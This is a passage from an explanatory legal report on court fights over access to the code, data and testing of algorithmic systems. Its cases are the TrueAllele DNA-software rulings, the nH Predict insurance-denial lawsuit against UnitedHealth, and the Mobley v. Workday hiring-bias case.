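1. whether there is a rational basis for the order, including how far expert evidence supports the request;
2. how specific the request is;
3. how the court can safeguard the company's intellectual property, for example by a protective order;
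4. anything else particular to the case.

Pickett met the first test with a 24-page declaration from Adams, who had reviewed the code of two rival programs. The same court had recently set aside an order to disclose the algorithms behind a ballistics-imaging device because the defendant in that case had offered the judge nothing concrete. Before seeing any code, a challenger therefore needs an expert who can explain what the code would reveal that the published studies do not.

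If a defendant shows the need, the state must produce the source code and the supporting documents on testing, design, program requirements, bug reports and change logs. Bug reports and change logs may be more useful than the code to a defence team with little time. A bug report describes a known fault, and a change log helps an expert work out whether the version used in the case still had it.

### The terms of the order

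Cybergenetics had offered to let an expert see the code, and much of the dispute was about the conditions.

| Term | Cybergenetics's first offer | Defence's proposed order |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Company chooses time and place, supervises and films | Stand-alone computer that Cybergenetics provides |
| Notes | By hand only, and the expert surrenders them | Notes, software tools and screenshots of relevant lines |
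| Access | A defence expert with no interest in competing products | People who accept the order's terms, but no competitors |
| Breach | Automatic $1 million penalty | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful breach |

The company later let the expert keep the notes, and the state offered to hold the inspection at the prosecutor's office, but the penalty and the handwriting rule stayed. The state also wanted the defence to carry $3 million of liability insurance. The appeals judges could find no case with such harsh terms. They pointed to the model order that a federal court in northern California publishes for patent disputes, which lets reviewers print parts of the code and sets no financial penalty. Perlin had estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read the code. Adams wanted to run it as well as read it, and to consult biologists and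 statisticians about what he saw. The judges left the details to the trial judge but wrote that sanctions for a leak could include contempt of court.

The trial court issued a protective order on March 1, 2021, according to *TrueAllele Source Code*, Cybergenetics' list of these disputes. The state lost its request for reconsideration on March 2, and the New Jersey Supreme Court granted a stay on March 4, Schwartz reports, so that the state could seek permission to appeal. The company's list ends with that request, dated March 22. There seems to be no public record of a ruling on it, or of anyone reviewing the code for Pickett.

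The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania also ordered disclosure that February, in *United States v. Lafon Ellis* (2021), after Cybergenetics had said it was unwilling to disclose the code. According to Matthews (2022), a computer scientist who supported disclosure in both cases, this was the first federal order for the TrueAllele code, and it covered third-party code as well. The order bars further disclosure, as the digital-rights group EFF explains. This disadvantages later defendants, because an expert's findings in one case can't be shared with them unless a court lifts the order.

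### What reviewers found in other tools

The Pickett judges justified their order largely by citing errors in three other forensic tools. The evidence about those tools is more mixed than the opinion suggests.

The Alcotest is a breathalyser that police in New Jersey used. In 2008 the state's Supreme Court ordered its maker, Draeger, to disclose the device's code for independent review, and the reviewers found significant errors. Defence lawyers told the Pickett court that two of these errors had affected how prosecutors used Alcotest results.

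New York City's medical examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), a probabilistic genotyping program, and used it in thousands of prosecutions. When a federal judge made the city release the code, Adams discovered that the program dropped some loci from the calculation, without notifying the user, if certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. The Pickett judges concluded that FST had overestimated the likelihood of guilt and that the city had to abandon it. Schwartz disputed this. The city said it had changed software to keep up with FBI standards, a state committee found no merit in the complaints, and in 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the use of FST after a hearing at which Adams had testified about the dropped loci. Schwartz also cited an article by members of a rival software team, who thought the routine largely harmless. Even if they are right, FST is the best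 example of what code review can do, because the review found behaviour that the program's published description left out.

STRmix is TrueAllele's main competitor. The Pickett judges wrote that independent analysts had reviewed its code and uncovered false results in 60 cases in Queensland, Australia. Its makers replied that nobody had found any of its 14 known coding errors by code review or in a court case (STRmix, 2021). Users or the company noticed three because of odd results, and found the other eleven by recalculating intermediate steps separately. In Queensland, the laboratory's own analysts found the fault. The laboratory reissued 24 statements before the cases came to court. In some, the reported ratio did not change because Australian laboratories cap it at 100 billion.

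STRmix's makers appear to be right about how the errors came to light, and the court acknowledges later in its Pickett opinion that testing came first. The company's reply also weakens the case for code review in another way, because outside experts had inspected the STRmix code three times while some of the errors were in it and missed them. However, a defendant who wanted to check STRmix as its makers do, by recalculating intermediate steps, would need the program's intermediate results as well as the final ratio in the prosecution's report.

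### When testing is enough

According to Cybergenetics, the state argued in its motion for reconsideration in Pickett that "science means testing". The company takes the same view in *Access to TrueAllele Software by Legal Teams*, under which defence lawyers and experts can request use of the working program. Testing shows whether the software gets the right answer, which is what matters most to a court. An expert can mix the DNA of known people and check whether the program wrongly excludes or includes anyone.

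Validation studies can miss rare faults. The makers of STRmix reviewed more than 20,000 cases in South Australia and New Zealand and found that one coding error had taken effect in 22 of them, or about one in 900. One of the main TrueAllele studies covered 72 criminal cases in Virginia. A fault that rare would have had about one chance in thirteen of appearing in it, and somebody would still have had to notice it. Matthews and another computer scientist, Mats Heimdahl, estimated that TrueAllele would contain about six flaws per 1,000 lines, or about 1,000 in all, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). That rate is an industry average, and many flaws have no effect on the results.

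New York's highest court held in *People v. Wakefield* on April 26, 2022 that TrueAllele's approach was generally accepted and that the trial judge had not erred in refusing the defence the code, either for the Frye hearing or for cross-examination at trial, according to the New York Appellate Digest's *The DNA Evidence Generated by the TrueAllele Casework System Was Properly Admitted*. Three judges agreed with the outcome only because they thought any error was harmless on the facts. They thought the prosecutor had not shown that disinterested people with access to the code had properly validated the method. They also wrote that whether a defendant could get the code under a protective order remained open, so a New York defendant can still ask for the code on those terms.

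The prosecution's argument did best in a 2026 case with much fuller evidence. Police in Pennsylvania found a gun in a bag with Hunter Anderson's identification, and TrueAllele produced a ratio of 11.5 trillion. In *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, Bove (2026) wrote for the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, and upheld the trial judge's refusal to order disclosure of the code. Federal courts test expert evidence under the Daubert standard, which asks whether a method is reliable, considering factors such as testing, error rates and peer review. The government had presented 42 validation studies, eight of them peer-reviewed, according to the National Law Review's *DNA Software Meets the Daubert Standard According to the Third Circuit* (2026). Proposed Rule 707 would extend a test similar to Daubert to machine output offered without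 an expert.

Anderson's lawyers had also received much more than Pickett's. They had the algorithm, a log of changes to the code, and the chance to use a computer running TrueAllele with about 27,000 DNA profiles. Cybergenetics had run the data through five unaffiliated programs, which gave similar ratios. This agreement is better evidence against a coding error than another study by the vendor would be, because five separate teams are unlikely to have made the same mistake. It is weaker evidence against a wrong assumption that all six programs share, and Cybergenetics ran the comparison itself.

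The error rates are less convincing. The Virginia study, which Perlin co-wrote, found a false positive rate of 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000. For a ratio as high as Anderson's, the government's expert estimated an error rate of about one in 146 trillion. Nobody can run that many comparisons, so that figure must come from a model. Bove also noted that the defence's experts had seen the code in a different case, yet counsel had not linked the industry average of six errors per 1,000 lines to TrueAllele. The criticism is fair, although a protective order from the other case may have limited what the experts could use.

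Bove wrote that Daubert "is not a criminal discovery device". Anderson lost on whether the evidence was reliable enough to admit, so defendants can still try to subpoena the vendor, as the defence did in Ellis. A defendant in New Jersey may therefore face different rules in state and federal court. According to Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026), higher courts have upheld TrueAllele's reliability in all nine appeals on the question, including one in the Louisiana Supreme Court in 2025.

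Defendants can also challenge how a laboratory used a method, rather than the software's code. In 2025 a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence against Tyler Johnston because of gaps in that laboratory's capabilities. The sample came from a comforter that six biological relatives had used, which made the analysis unusually hard, and the government had not given the laboratory the facts it needed, according to NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*. The government appealed.

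### Whether a trade-secret privilege belongs in criminal cases

New Jersey law lets the owner of a trade secret refuse to disclose it unless the refusal would "tend to conceal fraud or otherwise work injustice". The Appellate Division kept this privilege but held that it gives way when a defendant shows enough need. The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that criminal courts should not recognise the privilege at all. In her view it has little basis in legal history, harms defendants, and gives companies more protection than they need, because judges can already limit disclosure with protective orders.

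Under the Pickett rule, a defendant must persuade the judge that he needs code he has never seen. Pickett could do so because Adams had already reviewed STRmix and FST, but few defendants have such an expert. Without the privilege, a defendant would request the code like any other relevant evidence, and the vendor would have to justify limits on its use.

Vendors reply that courts can punish a leak under a protective order only if somebody can trace it. Perlin said that at least ten other groups had developed similar software, so a leak could cost his company a lot. That risk is a good reason to exclude competitors and control copies, but civil courts manage it when rival companies sue each other over software. Wexler's argument is especially persuasive against a vendor like Cybergenetics, whose founder testified that the program worked but refused to let the defence check it on workable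 terms.

### What carries over to a neural network

The list of documents in Pickett would need to change for a neural network, such as a language model or most modern facial-recognition software. A network's behaviour depends mostly on its weights, so the code that runs it can be short and much the same from one vendor to the next. An order for "source code" alone could leave an expert with almost nothing to examine.

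An expert can check whether TrueAllele's code follows its published method. A neural network's weights can't be checked this way, because nobody writes down the steps by which the network should get from a face to a name or from a file to a summary. The case for testing is therefore stronger for a network than for TrueAllele, provided that the challenger can choose the tests. The most useful things to request are the weights or black-box access to the exact version used, the vendor's test results, the record of version changes, and a description of the training data. That description can show, for instance, whether the developers trained a facial-recognition system on few faces like the defendant's.

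Upturn's point about versions matters more for a language model than for TrueAllele, because a vendor can replace the model or change the prompt without the deployer noticing. Both kinds of system can also give different results when run again on the same input. TrueAllele uses random sampling, and Pickett's lawyers said that repeated runs on the same sample were likely to give vastly different ratios. An order should therefore let the expert run the system many times.

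Whitlock could not use the Pickett ruling directly, because it rests on a criminal defendant's right to present a complete defence. But the protective order it describes comes from civil litigation, where courts often let opposing experts inspect source code. If she sued, her lawyer could propose similar terms for the vendor's prompt and test records. The terms could also give her expert a working copy of the system and permission to discuss the results with a nurse.

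## nH Predict: insurance denials and discovery without the source code

In *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, patients and their families are suing a US health insurer over nH Predict, software that estimates how long someone will need nursing care after leaving hospital. In March 2026 a judge refused them the source code but ordered the insurer to hand over much other material, because they have to prove that the insurer broke a promise and the code would not help them much with that. The TrueAllele defendants, by contrast, wanted the code because they suspected the program of calculating something wrongly.

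### What nH Predict estimates

Medicare is the US public health insurance program for older people. Some members choose a Medicare Advantage plan, in which a private insurer provides the benefits. These plans cover post-acute care, which is treatment after a serious illness or injury, often in a skilled nursing facility that provides daily nursing or rehabilitation.

naviHealth, which UnitedHealth bought in 2020, reviews such claims for it. Its nH Predict tool compares a new patient with past ones. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool estimates how long the patient will stay in the nursing facility, how much therapy she will have, how far she will recover, where she will go afterwards and how much help she will need there. nH Predict is a predictive model, not a language model. The insurance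 critic Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, puts the tool's database at about six million patients.

Suppose the tool matches a woman with a broken hip to patients who stayed 17 days on average. That figure describes how long similar people stayed, which may differ from how long she needs. If insurers cut some of those earlier stays short, the prediction reflects those cuts.

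Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. Potter reports that UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth Group admits the fractures, the denial and the appeals on Lokken's behalf, but denies that software made the decision.

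The families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who did not follow it. Potter adds that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 per cent of their projected length. If the target applied to each patient rather than to an average, it would leave about four hours' leeway on a 17-day stay.

UnitedHealth replies that nH Predict helps staff plan a patient's discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, therapists and similar professionals, may approve care but not deny it. If a coordinator is unsure, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors. The company maintains that these doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool.

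The two accounts differ less than they appear to. UnitedHealth concedes that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still qualifies, though it says they also use their own clinical judgment. The tool can therefore affect who is denied coverage even if a doctor signs every denial, because a patient whose case nobody reviews until day 40 will not lose coverage on day 17.

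### Why only the contract claims survived

The families sued in November 2023 and brought seven claims under state law. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of them because federal law overrode them (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2025). Under a federal statute, the standards for Medicare Advantage plans override any state law except those on licensing and solvency. The federal appeals court for the region interprets this to cover state laws that regulate the same subject as a federal standard, and federal rules already govern which services a plan covers and how it makes coverage decisions.

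This defeated the claim that UnitedHealth had handled insurance claims in bad faith, because the judge would have had to decide whether it was reasonable to deny the care and to use nH Predict in doing so. Claims of unjust enrichment and of breaches of Oregon, Minnesota and California insurance law failed on similar grounds.

The plan documents, however, said that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care, and did not mention AI. The judge would only have to compare what UnitedHealth did with what it had written to rule on that promise. He therefore let the families argue that UnitedHealth had broken the contract and that it had violated the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing, a duty not to deprive the other side of what the contract promises.

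Under this claim, the accuracy of nH Predict doesn't matter, because whether UnitedHealth kept its promise depends only on whether clinicians or software made the decisions. The families' case therefore rests on the last of the five grounds of challenge, that the deployer used a system despite promising human judgment.

The insurer asked Tunheim to reconsider, arguing in its *Letter from Defendants* (2025) that the promise tracks a Medicare regulation, so federal law should override the contract claims too. The argument has some force, since a promise that repeats a federal rule is not obviously independent of it. Tunheim refused in June 2025 but limited the families' claims to breaches of the plan's own terms. An appeals court might rule differently.

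The wording of the promise could also cause trouble, because care coordinators are arguably "clinical services staff". UnitedHealth might say that it kept its word even if a coordinator followed the prediction closely. The families would answer that a nurse who risks her job by disagreeing with the prediction is not making a decision.

Members must normally finish Medicare's appeals process before they sue, and none of these families had. Tunheim excused them because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that got near the end of the process so that no case reached a court. At this stage he had to take those allegations as true. He also accepted that patients who had gone without care suffered harm that a later payment could not repair.

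### What the judge ordered and refused

UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, and both are defendants, so UnitedHealth could not argue, as Houston's school district did, that the records belonged to someone else. It argued about relevance instead. In August 2025 it asked to limit the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named patients' cases, and to seek judgment before discovery went further. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins refused, Becker's reported in *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

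By February 2026 UnitedHealth had produced over 5,500 documents, and the families asked for more in seven categories. Elkins ruled on those requests on March 9 (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026).

| Subject | What UnitedHealth must produce | What Elkins refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claims policies | Policies and training for skilled nursing facilities, and documents discussing nH Predict, back to January 2017 | Records on inpatient rehabilitation and long-term acute care hospitals; documents on compliance with accepted medical standards |
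| Development of nH Predict | Documents on how it works, its goals, its expected benefits and whether its makers meant it to supplant doctors; the developers' names | Data, rules, source code and medical guidelines |
| Purchase of naviHealth | Documents on buying it to handle post-acute claims, and projected savings on those claims | The businesses' overall value, revenue and profits |
| Investigations | Documents on government investigations of nH Predict or other AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations of other algorithms or AI tools |
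| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors, back to November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
| AI Review Board, an internal oversight body | Its documents on nH Predict and its members' names | Nothing |
| Staff who ended coverage | Names and contact details of those involved in 300 patients' cases; names of those who trained staff to use nH Predict | Names for every patient in the proposed class, which would run to thousands of employees |

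Elkins refused discovery of the source code because she was not persuaded that it was relevant to the contract claims. Secrecy played no part in her reasoning, so a protective order, which only addresses confidentiality, would not have helped the Lokken families. In Pickett's case, by contrast, the code was plainly relevant, and the judges had to weigh his need for it against the company's interests.

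The refusal follows from Tunheim's ruling a year earlier. If the bad-faith claim had survived, the parties would have argued over whether nH Predict was a reasonable basis for denying care, and it would have been hard to call the data and medical guidelines behind it irrelevant. Lawyers who want to examine a model should therefore first check that at least one of their claims depends on how well the model works.

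The contract claims did give the families access to evidence about how people used the tool. UnitedHealth objected to producing anything from before July 2019, when it started using nH Predict. Elkins replied that the families could compare the company's training, incentives and denials before and after that date, and that any change might be circumstantial evidence of a breach. She also rejected the argument that the AI Review Board had nothing to do with a contract, finding that the board's oversight of nH Predict bore directly on the conduct at issue.

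The families could prove a broken promise from this material. An early planning document might describe savings from giving doctors less to decide. Evaluations might show that coordinators lost pay when patients stayed longer than predicted. The staff in the 300 cases could testify about how long a doctor spent on each file and how often anyone overruled the prediction. The families may not get every such document, because discovery excludes privileged ones, and UnitedHealth has already warned that lawyers were heavily involved in the purchase of naviHealth. Privilege is also an obstacle to obtaining the bias tests in the lawsuit over Workday's hiring software.

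An expert could also compare the predicted discharge dates with the dates on which coverage ended. A close match would suggest that reviewers followed the predictions, but a careful doctor would often agree with a good prediction. Patients who had a setback after the prediction, such as an infection, would be more informative, because a doctor who read the file would probably have extended their stay and someone following the prediction would not. An expert can make this comparison without the model if UnitedHealth kept the predictions.

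### What the denial rates show

In October 2024 the majority staff of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a report on Medicare Advantage insurers. According to Elkins's order, the report confirmed that UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Elkins cited this as a reason to allow discovery into the earlier years, but she did not have to decide what caused the rise.

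The figure is weak evidence that the software caused the increase. UnitedHealth brought in naviHealth's staff and procedures in the same month as nH Predict, so a before-and-after comparison can't separate their effects. The pandemic began less than a year later and disrupted hospital care. UnitedHealth maintains that naviHealth never used nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals, which are also forms of post-acute care. If so, the tool can't have directly caused any increase there.

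Those facilities would make a useful comparison. If denials rose as fast where naviHealth didn't use the tool, the cause was probably something else, such as stricter staff. But Elkins denied the families records on policies and practices there because they had offered no evidence against a sworn statement that the tool played no part. Her reasoning is sound if the only question is whether nH Predict decided those claims, but the ruling makes the tool's effect elsewhere harder to isolate.

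The insurer told the court that in May 2023 its coordinators stopped using nH Predict in prior authorization, the review before a patient enters a facility. The families could also check whether denials at that stage fell afterwards. A fall would support their case, though the press had begun to report on the tool that spring, which might have changed the insurer's behaviour anyway.

News reports often attribute a "90 per cent error rate" to nH Predict. Potter traces this to the complaint, in which the families allege that about 90 per cent of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. On those figures, 10,000 denials would produce 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would have tested the other 9,980. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, as with the reviewed budgets in Idaho, so the true error rate is probably lower than 90 per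 cent, though it could still be high. UnitedHealth denies the allegation.

### The case by December 2026

Elkins gave UnitedHealth 21 days to comply. The company asked for more time because of the volume of data and the difficulty of collecting records almost nine years old, and she moved the deadline to April 29, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*. The *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) granted another short extension. The families did not oppose either request.

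The next major step is class certification, when a judge decides whether the named plaintiffs may sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. In May 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota moved the deadline for the certification motion to December 31, with the case ready for trial about a year later (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). The families want to represent members who lost benefits "due to" the use of nH Predict. UnitedHealth may object that this requires a separate inquiry into each denial, so the families need evidence of a common practice, such as the incentives and targets.

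The parties spent much of the summer arguing about damages. Because the contract claims can't settle whether a patient deserved more care, the families propose to measure damages partly by what members overpaid for plans that lacked the promised review by clinicians. UnitedHealth invoked the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts refuse damages that would in effect replace a price a regulator has approved. Insurers' bids to the federal agency that runs Medicare determine the premiums.

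In *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026), the families replied that the deadline for new defences had passed more than a year earlier, and that their complaint was about a service they never received, not the approved price. Elkins still allowed the defence on September 1, in the *Scheduling Order* (2026). She moved the families' deadline for expert evidence to October 14 and told both sides to propose other new dates, so the December date for class certification may also have been postponed.

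The defence could eliminate the overpayment damages, but it also gives the families a reason to ask what UnitedHealth told the regulator about nH Predict. The families cite an earlier insurance case in which Tunheim declined to apply the doctrine because the insurer had not disclosed the disputed practice to the agency.

By early December 2026 no court had decided whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Party* (2026) reports that William Hull, one of the plaintiffs, died in February. Five of the eight remaining plaintiffs are now the estates of dead patients.

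### The suits against Humana and Cigna

Humana, the second-largest Medicare Advantage insurer, also used naviHealth's services and faces a similar class action in federal court in Kentucky, listed in Georgetown Law's litigation tracker. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) in that case gives Humana until January 13, 2027 to respond on class certification. If both cases reach judgment, they may show how much the outcomes depend on the wording of each insurer's plan documents.

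The California suit against Cigna concerns a different system, PxDx. According to the complaint, as Potter describes it, PxDx let Cigna's doctors deny claims in batches at about one a second. The parties dispute whether the doctors who signed the denials had reviewed the claims. Records of when each doctor signed could largely settle that, as the 50-second entry might in Whitlock's case, though one denial a second would be much harder to explain than 50 seconds. The *Minute Order* (2026) set deadlines of October 15, 2026 for the class certification motion and December 23 for Cigna's opposition.

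### What a patient can do

A patient can appeal without knowing whether software played any part in the decision. She receives a notice of non-coverage when her coverage in a nursing facility is about to end. According to UnitedHealth's February brief, she gets the detailed explanation only if she appeals, so an appeal is worth making even if she just wants to know the reasons.

Tunheim's opinion describes four levels of appeal. First, a Quality Improvement Organization, which is an independent body, reviews the insurer's decision. The patient can then ask the organization to reconsider, have a hearing before an administrative law judge, and finally go to the Medicare Appeals Council. Patients who hope to sue should normally complete all four levels, because Tunheim treated the Lokken families' situation as exceptional.

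The main question in such an appeal is whether she needs daily skilled nursing or rehabilitation that, as a practical matter, only a nursing facility can provide. The best evidence is a statement from her treating doctor and her therapists' daily notes. She can also ask the facility or her care coordinator for any nH Predict report, since UnitedHealth told the court that the tool gives information to members and families. If the report predates a setback, she can point that out.

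In 2023 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for prior authorization, according to KFF figures that Potter cites. Patients appealed only about 12 per cent of these denials, and more than 80 per cent of the appeals succeeded. The figures cover all kinds of treatment, and appeals against the end of a nursing stay may succeed more or less often. A patient who stays on after coverage ends may have to pay for her care during the appeal, as Lokken's family did.

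## Workday: hiring software, applicant data and privileged bias tests

UnitedHealth owns the company that ran nH Predict, so the families could demand the records from one corporate group. With hiring software, the vendor runs the program, but each employer owns the records of who applied and who got through. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants sued the vendor. By December 2026 they had a list of employers that used the disputed features, but the court had refused to make Workday hand over its bias tests or its customers' applicant data.

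### A lawsuit against the vendor

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells hiring software to employers, in federal court in San Francisco in February 2023. Mobley alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected each time, according to BIN News' *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, according to The Deep Dive's *Federal Court Orders Workday to Reveal Employers in AI Hiring Discrimination Case*. His CV lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so a program could detect a sign of his race even if no form asked for it.

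These facts are only weak evidence. The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through the platform in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers. That is about one offer for every 13 applications, so most applications end in rejection. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that nobody had read the application, but it could have come from a rule the employer set, such as automatically rejecting anyone without a required licence.

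The lawsuit concerns three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in a job posting with those in a CV and reports the match as strong, good, fair or low (Strydom, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, 2026). The other two, Spotlight and Fetch, came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. According to the court's descriptions, quoted in Favro's *AI Governance*, Spotlight helps an employer assess how well an application meets the job's requirements, and Fetch suggests people for open jobs. Someone whom Fetch leaves out receives no rejection and may never learn of the opening, so Fetch's effects are harder to count.

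Federal discrimination laws bind employers and their agents, and Mobley had to argue that Workday, a software company, belonged to one of the categories those laws cover. Judge Rita Lin rejected his argument that Workday was an employment agency because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, as Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains. In July 2024, she accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent. Mobley alleged that employers had handed Workday a traditional part of hiring, rejecting some candidates and recommending others.

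She illustrated the limit of this theory with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birthdate and remove everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday can therefore be liable only for what its own AI does, and an applicant rejected under a rule the employer wrote has no claim against Workday.

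The agent theory gives challengers a practical advantage that the Houston teachers, who did not sue SAS, lacked. As a defendant, Workday must answer requests for documents, and its staff must testify. In June 2026 Lin also refused to dismiss claims under California's employment law. According to Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, that law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not the employer is liable.

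The plaintiffs, now four named people, allege discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case rests on disparate impact, and the plaintiffs need outcome data to prove it. They can't count on federal agencies to collect that data. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that President Trump ordered the agencies in April 2025 to stop using the disparate impact theory in civil-rights enforcement. The age claim is also weaker because two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age discrimination statute does not let job applicants, as opposed to employees, sue over disparate impact. Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday take the question to the Ninth Circuit early, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

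### Which employers had switched the tools on

In May 2025 Lin preliminarily certified the age claim as a collective action, which people must opt in to join. The US District Court for the Northern District of California explained that the order let Mobley notify applicants in a similar position, and that Workday could contest the grouping after more discovery. The collective covers applicants aged 40 or over whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened. An applicant can't know whether she belongs to it, because each employer decides which features to use and none has to tell her.

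Workday argued that people screened by HiredScore's features should be excluded from the case, partly because it had bought HiredScore after Mobley sued. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Denies Workday's Bid to Narrow AI-Powered Age Bias Claims* (2025) reports that Lin ruled against Workday in late July 2025. She treated the features as part of the same job application platform and gave Workday until August 20 to propose a timeline for identifying the customers that had enabled them.

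The two sides then disagreed about who should see the names of Workday's customers. The plaintiffs wanted people to pick the employers they had applied to from a list of all its customers over the relevant years. According to HR Dive, Workday objected that this would unfairly harm its customers, and Lin let it give a list of employers that had enabled the AI features to an outside administrator, who would check whether each person was eligible. Workday gave the plaintiffs' lawyers a customer list on October 7, 2025.

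The list made it possible to subpoena the right employers, but three months later the plaintiffs' lawyers had not subpoenaed any. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), Lin wrote that the evidence strongly suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel" and noted that they seemed not to have downloaded whole volumes of documents for months. She cancelled the class certification deadline two days before it was due and made them explain how they would finish. The rules of evidence were not yet the main obstacle, because the lawyers did not seem to have put enough work into a case that might involve hundreds of millions of applicants.

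### Why the bias tests stayed secret

The plaintiffs asked for Workday's bias tests as early as spring 2025. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, who handles the case's discovery disputes, asked for fuller arguments on the tests and on the customers' applicant data. The plaintiffs did not supply them and did not renew their request until April 2026. Beeler ruled on it in an order filed on May 29, 2026.

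Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the test data, the code and the results. In a sworn declaration, an in-house lawyer for Workday said that its attorneys chose the data for the tests, that the purpose was to get legal advice and not to run the business, that only people who needed the material for that advice could see it, and that nobody had submitted it to a regulator. On that evidence, Beeler found "more than mere direction" by lawyers (order quoted in Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). A company that had only copied a lawyer into its engineers' emails would probably have lost its privilege claim.

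The plaintiffs replied that the privilege covers communications, not facts, as the Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), and that a data file is a set of facts. Beeler accepted the principle but relied on *Suboh v. BellSouth*, a 2004 ruling from Georgia. It held that the raw data behind a statistical analysis is not privileged, but a lawyer's choices about what to compile and how to analyse it are, because they can reveal the lawyer's thinking. *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, by Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that advises defendants, points out that Workday claimed privilege only over its lawyers' selection, not over raw applicant records.

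The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived the privilege by telling the public in an "AI Fact Sheet" that it tested for bias, not keeping its audit data from 2023 and 2024, and showing an outside auditor the 2023 test data for Spotlight. Beeler rejected the argument, holding that mentioning outside court that the tests exist does not waive the privilege. The result would probably be different if Workday told the court that its tests found no bias, since a party can't rely on privileged material and also withhold it.

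Commentators disagree about whether the plaintiffs got any of the historical data behind the tests, but Beeler did not order Workday to produce any. She denied the request for the test data, code and results. She also declined to compel the older audit data because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it, Houston Harbaugh reports. According to PYMNTS, one legal analysis concluded that the underlying data "remains discoverable", which is correct as a statement of the *Suboh* rule but does not describe her order. Commentators also disagree about which features the privileged tests covered. Favro writes that they covered all three, but the passage of the order that Houston Harbaugh quotes mentions only Candidate Skills Match.

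The plaintiffs asked Lin to overturn the order, but on June 24 she left the privilege ruling in place, calling Beeler's decision "well-reasoned". The ruling does not bind other courts, and a company that tests mainly to satisfy a regulator would have a weaker claim to privilege.

### Why the applicant data stayed out of reach

Raw applicant records are not privileged, but Workday's customers own them. Workday's standard contract gives each customer "all right, title and interest" in its content, according to CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026). The contract lets Workday disclose that content when the law requires it, and the plaintiffs argued that a court order would meet this condition. The argument is circular, because the court could issue the order only if Workday already had control of the records. Beeler held that permission to obey an order is not a legal right to get the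 data on demand, especially since customers could go to court to stop the disclosure.

Lin sent back one question, whether Workday possessed the data even without controlling it, because the data is stored on Workday's servers. According to Strydom, the court decided in July 2026 that it did not, because each customer has a separate, password-protected account that the contract bars Workday from entering freely. The plaintiffs would have had a better argument under the practical-ability test that some other federal courts use, though the contract would still have counted against them.

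The alternative was to subpoena the employers, which Workday had suggested in 2025, according to Seyfarth's *Andy Scroggins Discusses Workday Dispute Signaling Shift in AI Bias Litigation* (2025). But when the plaintiffs did so, some of the employers told them to get the data from Workday. Beeler noted this in her order and encouraged the parties to work together, but did not order anyone to do anything.

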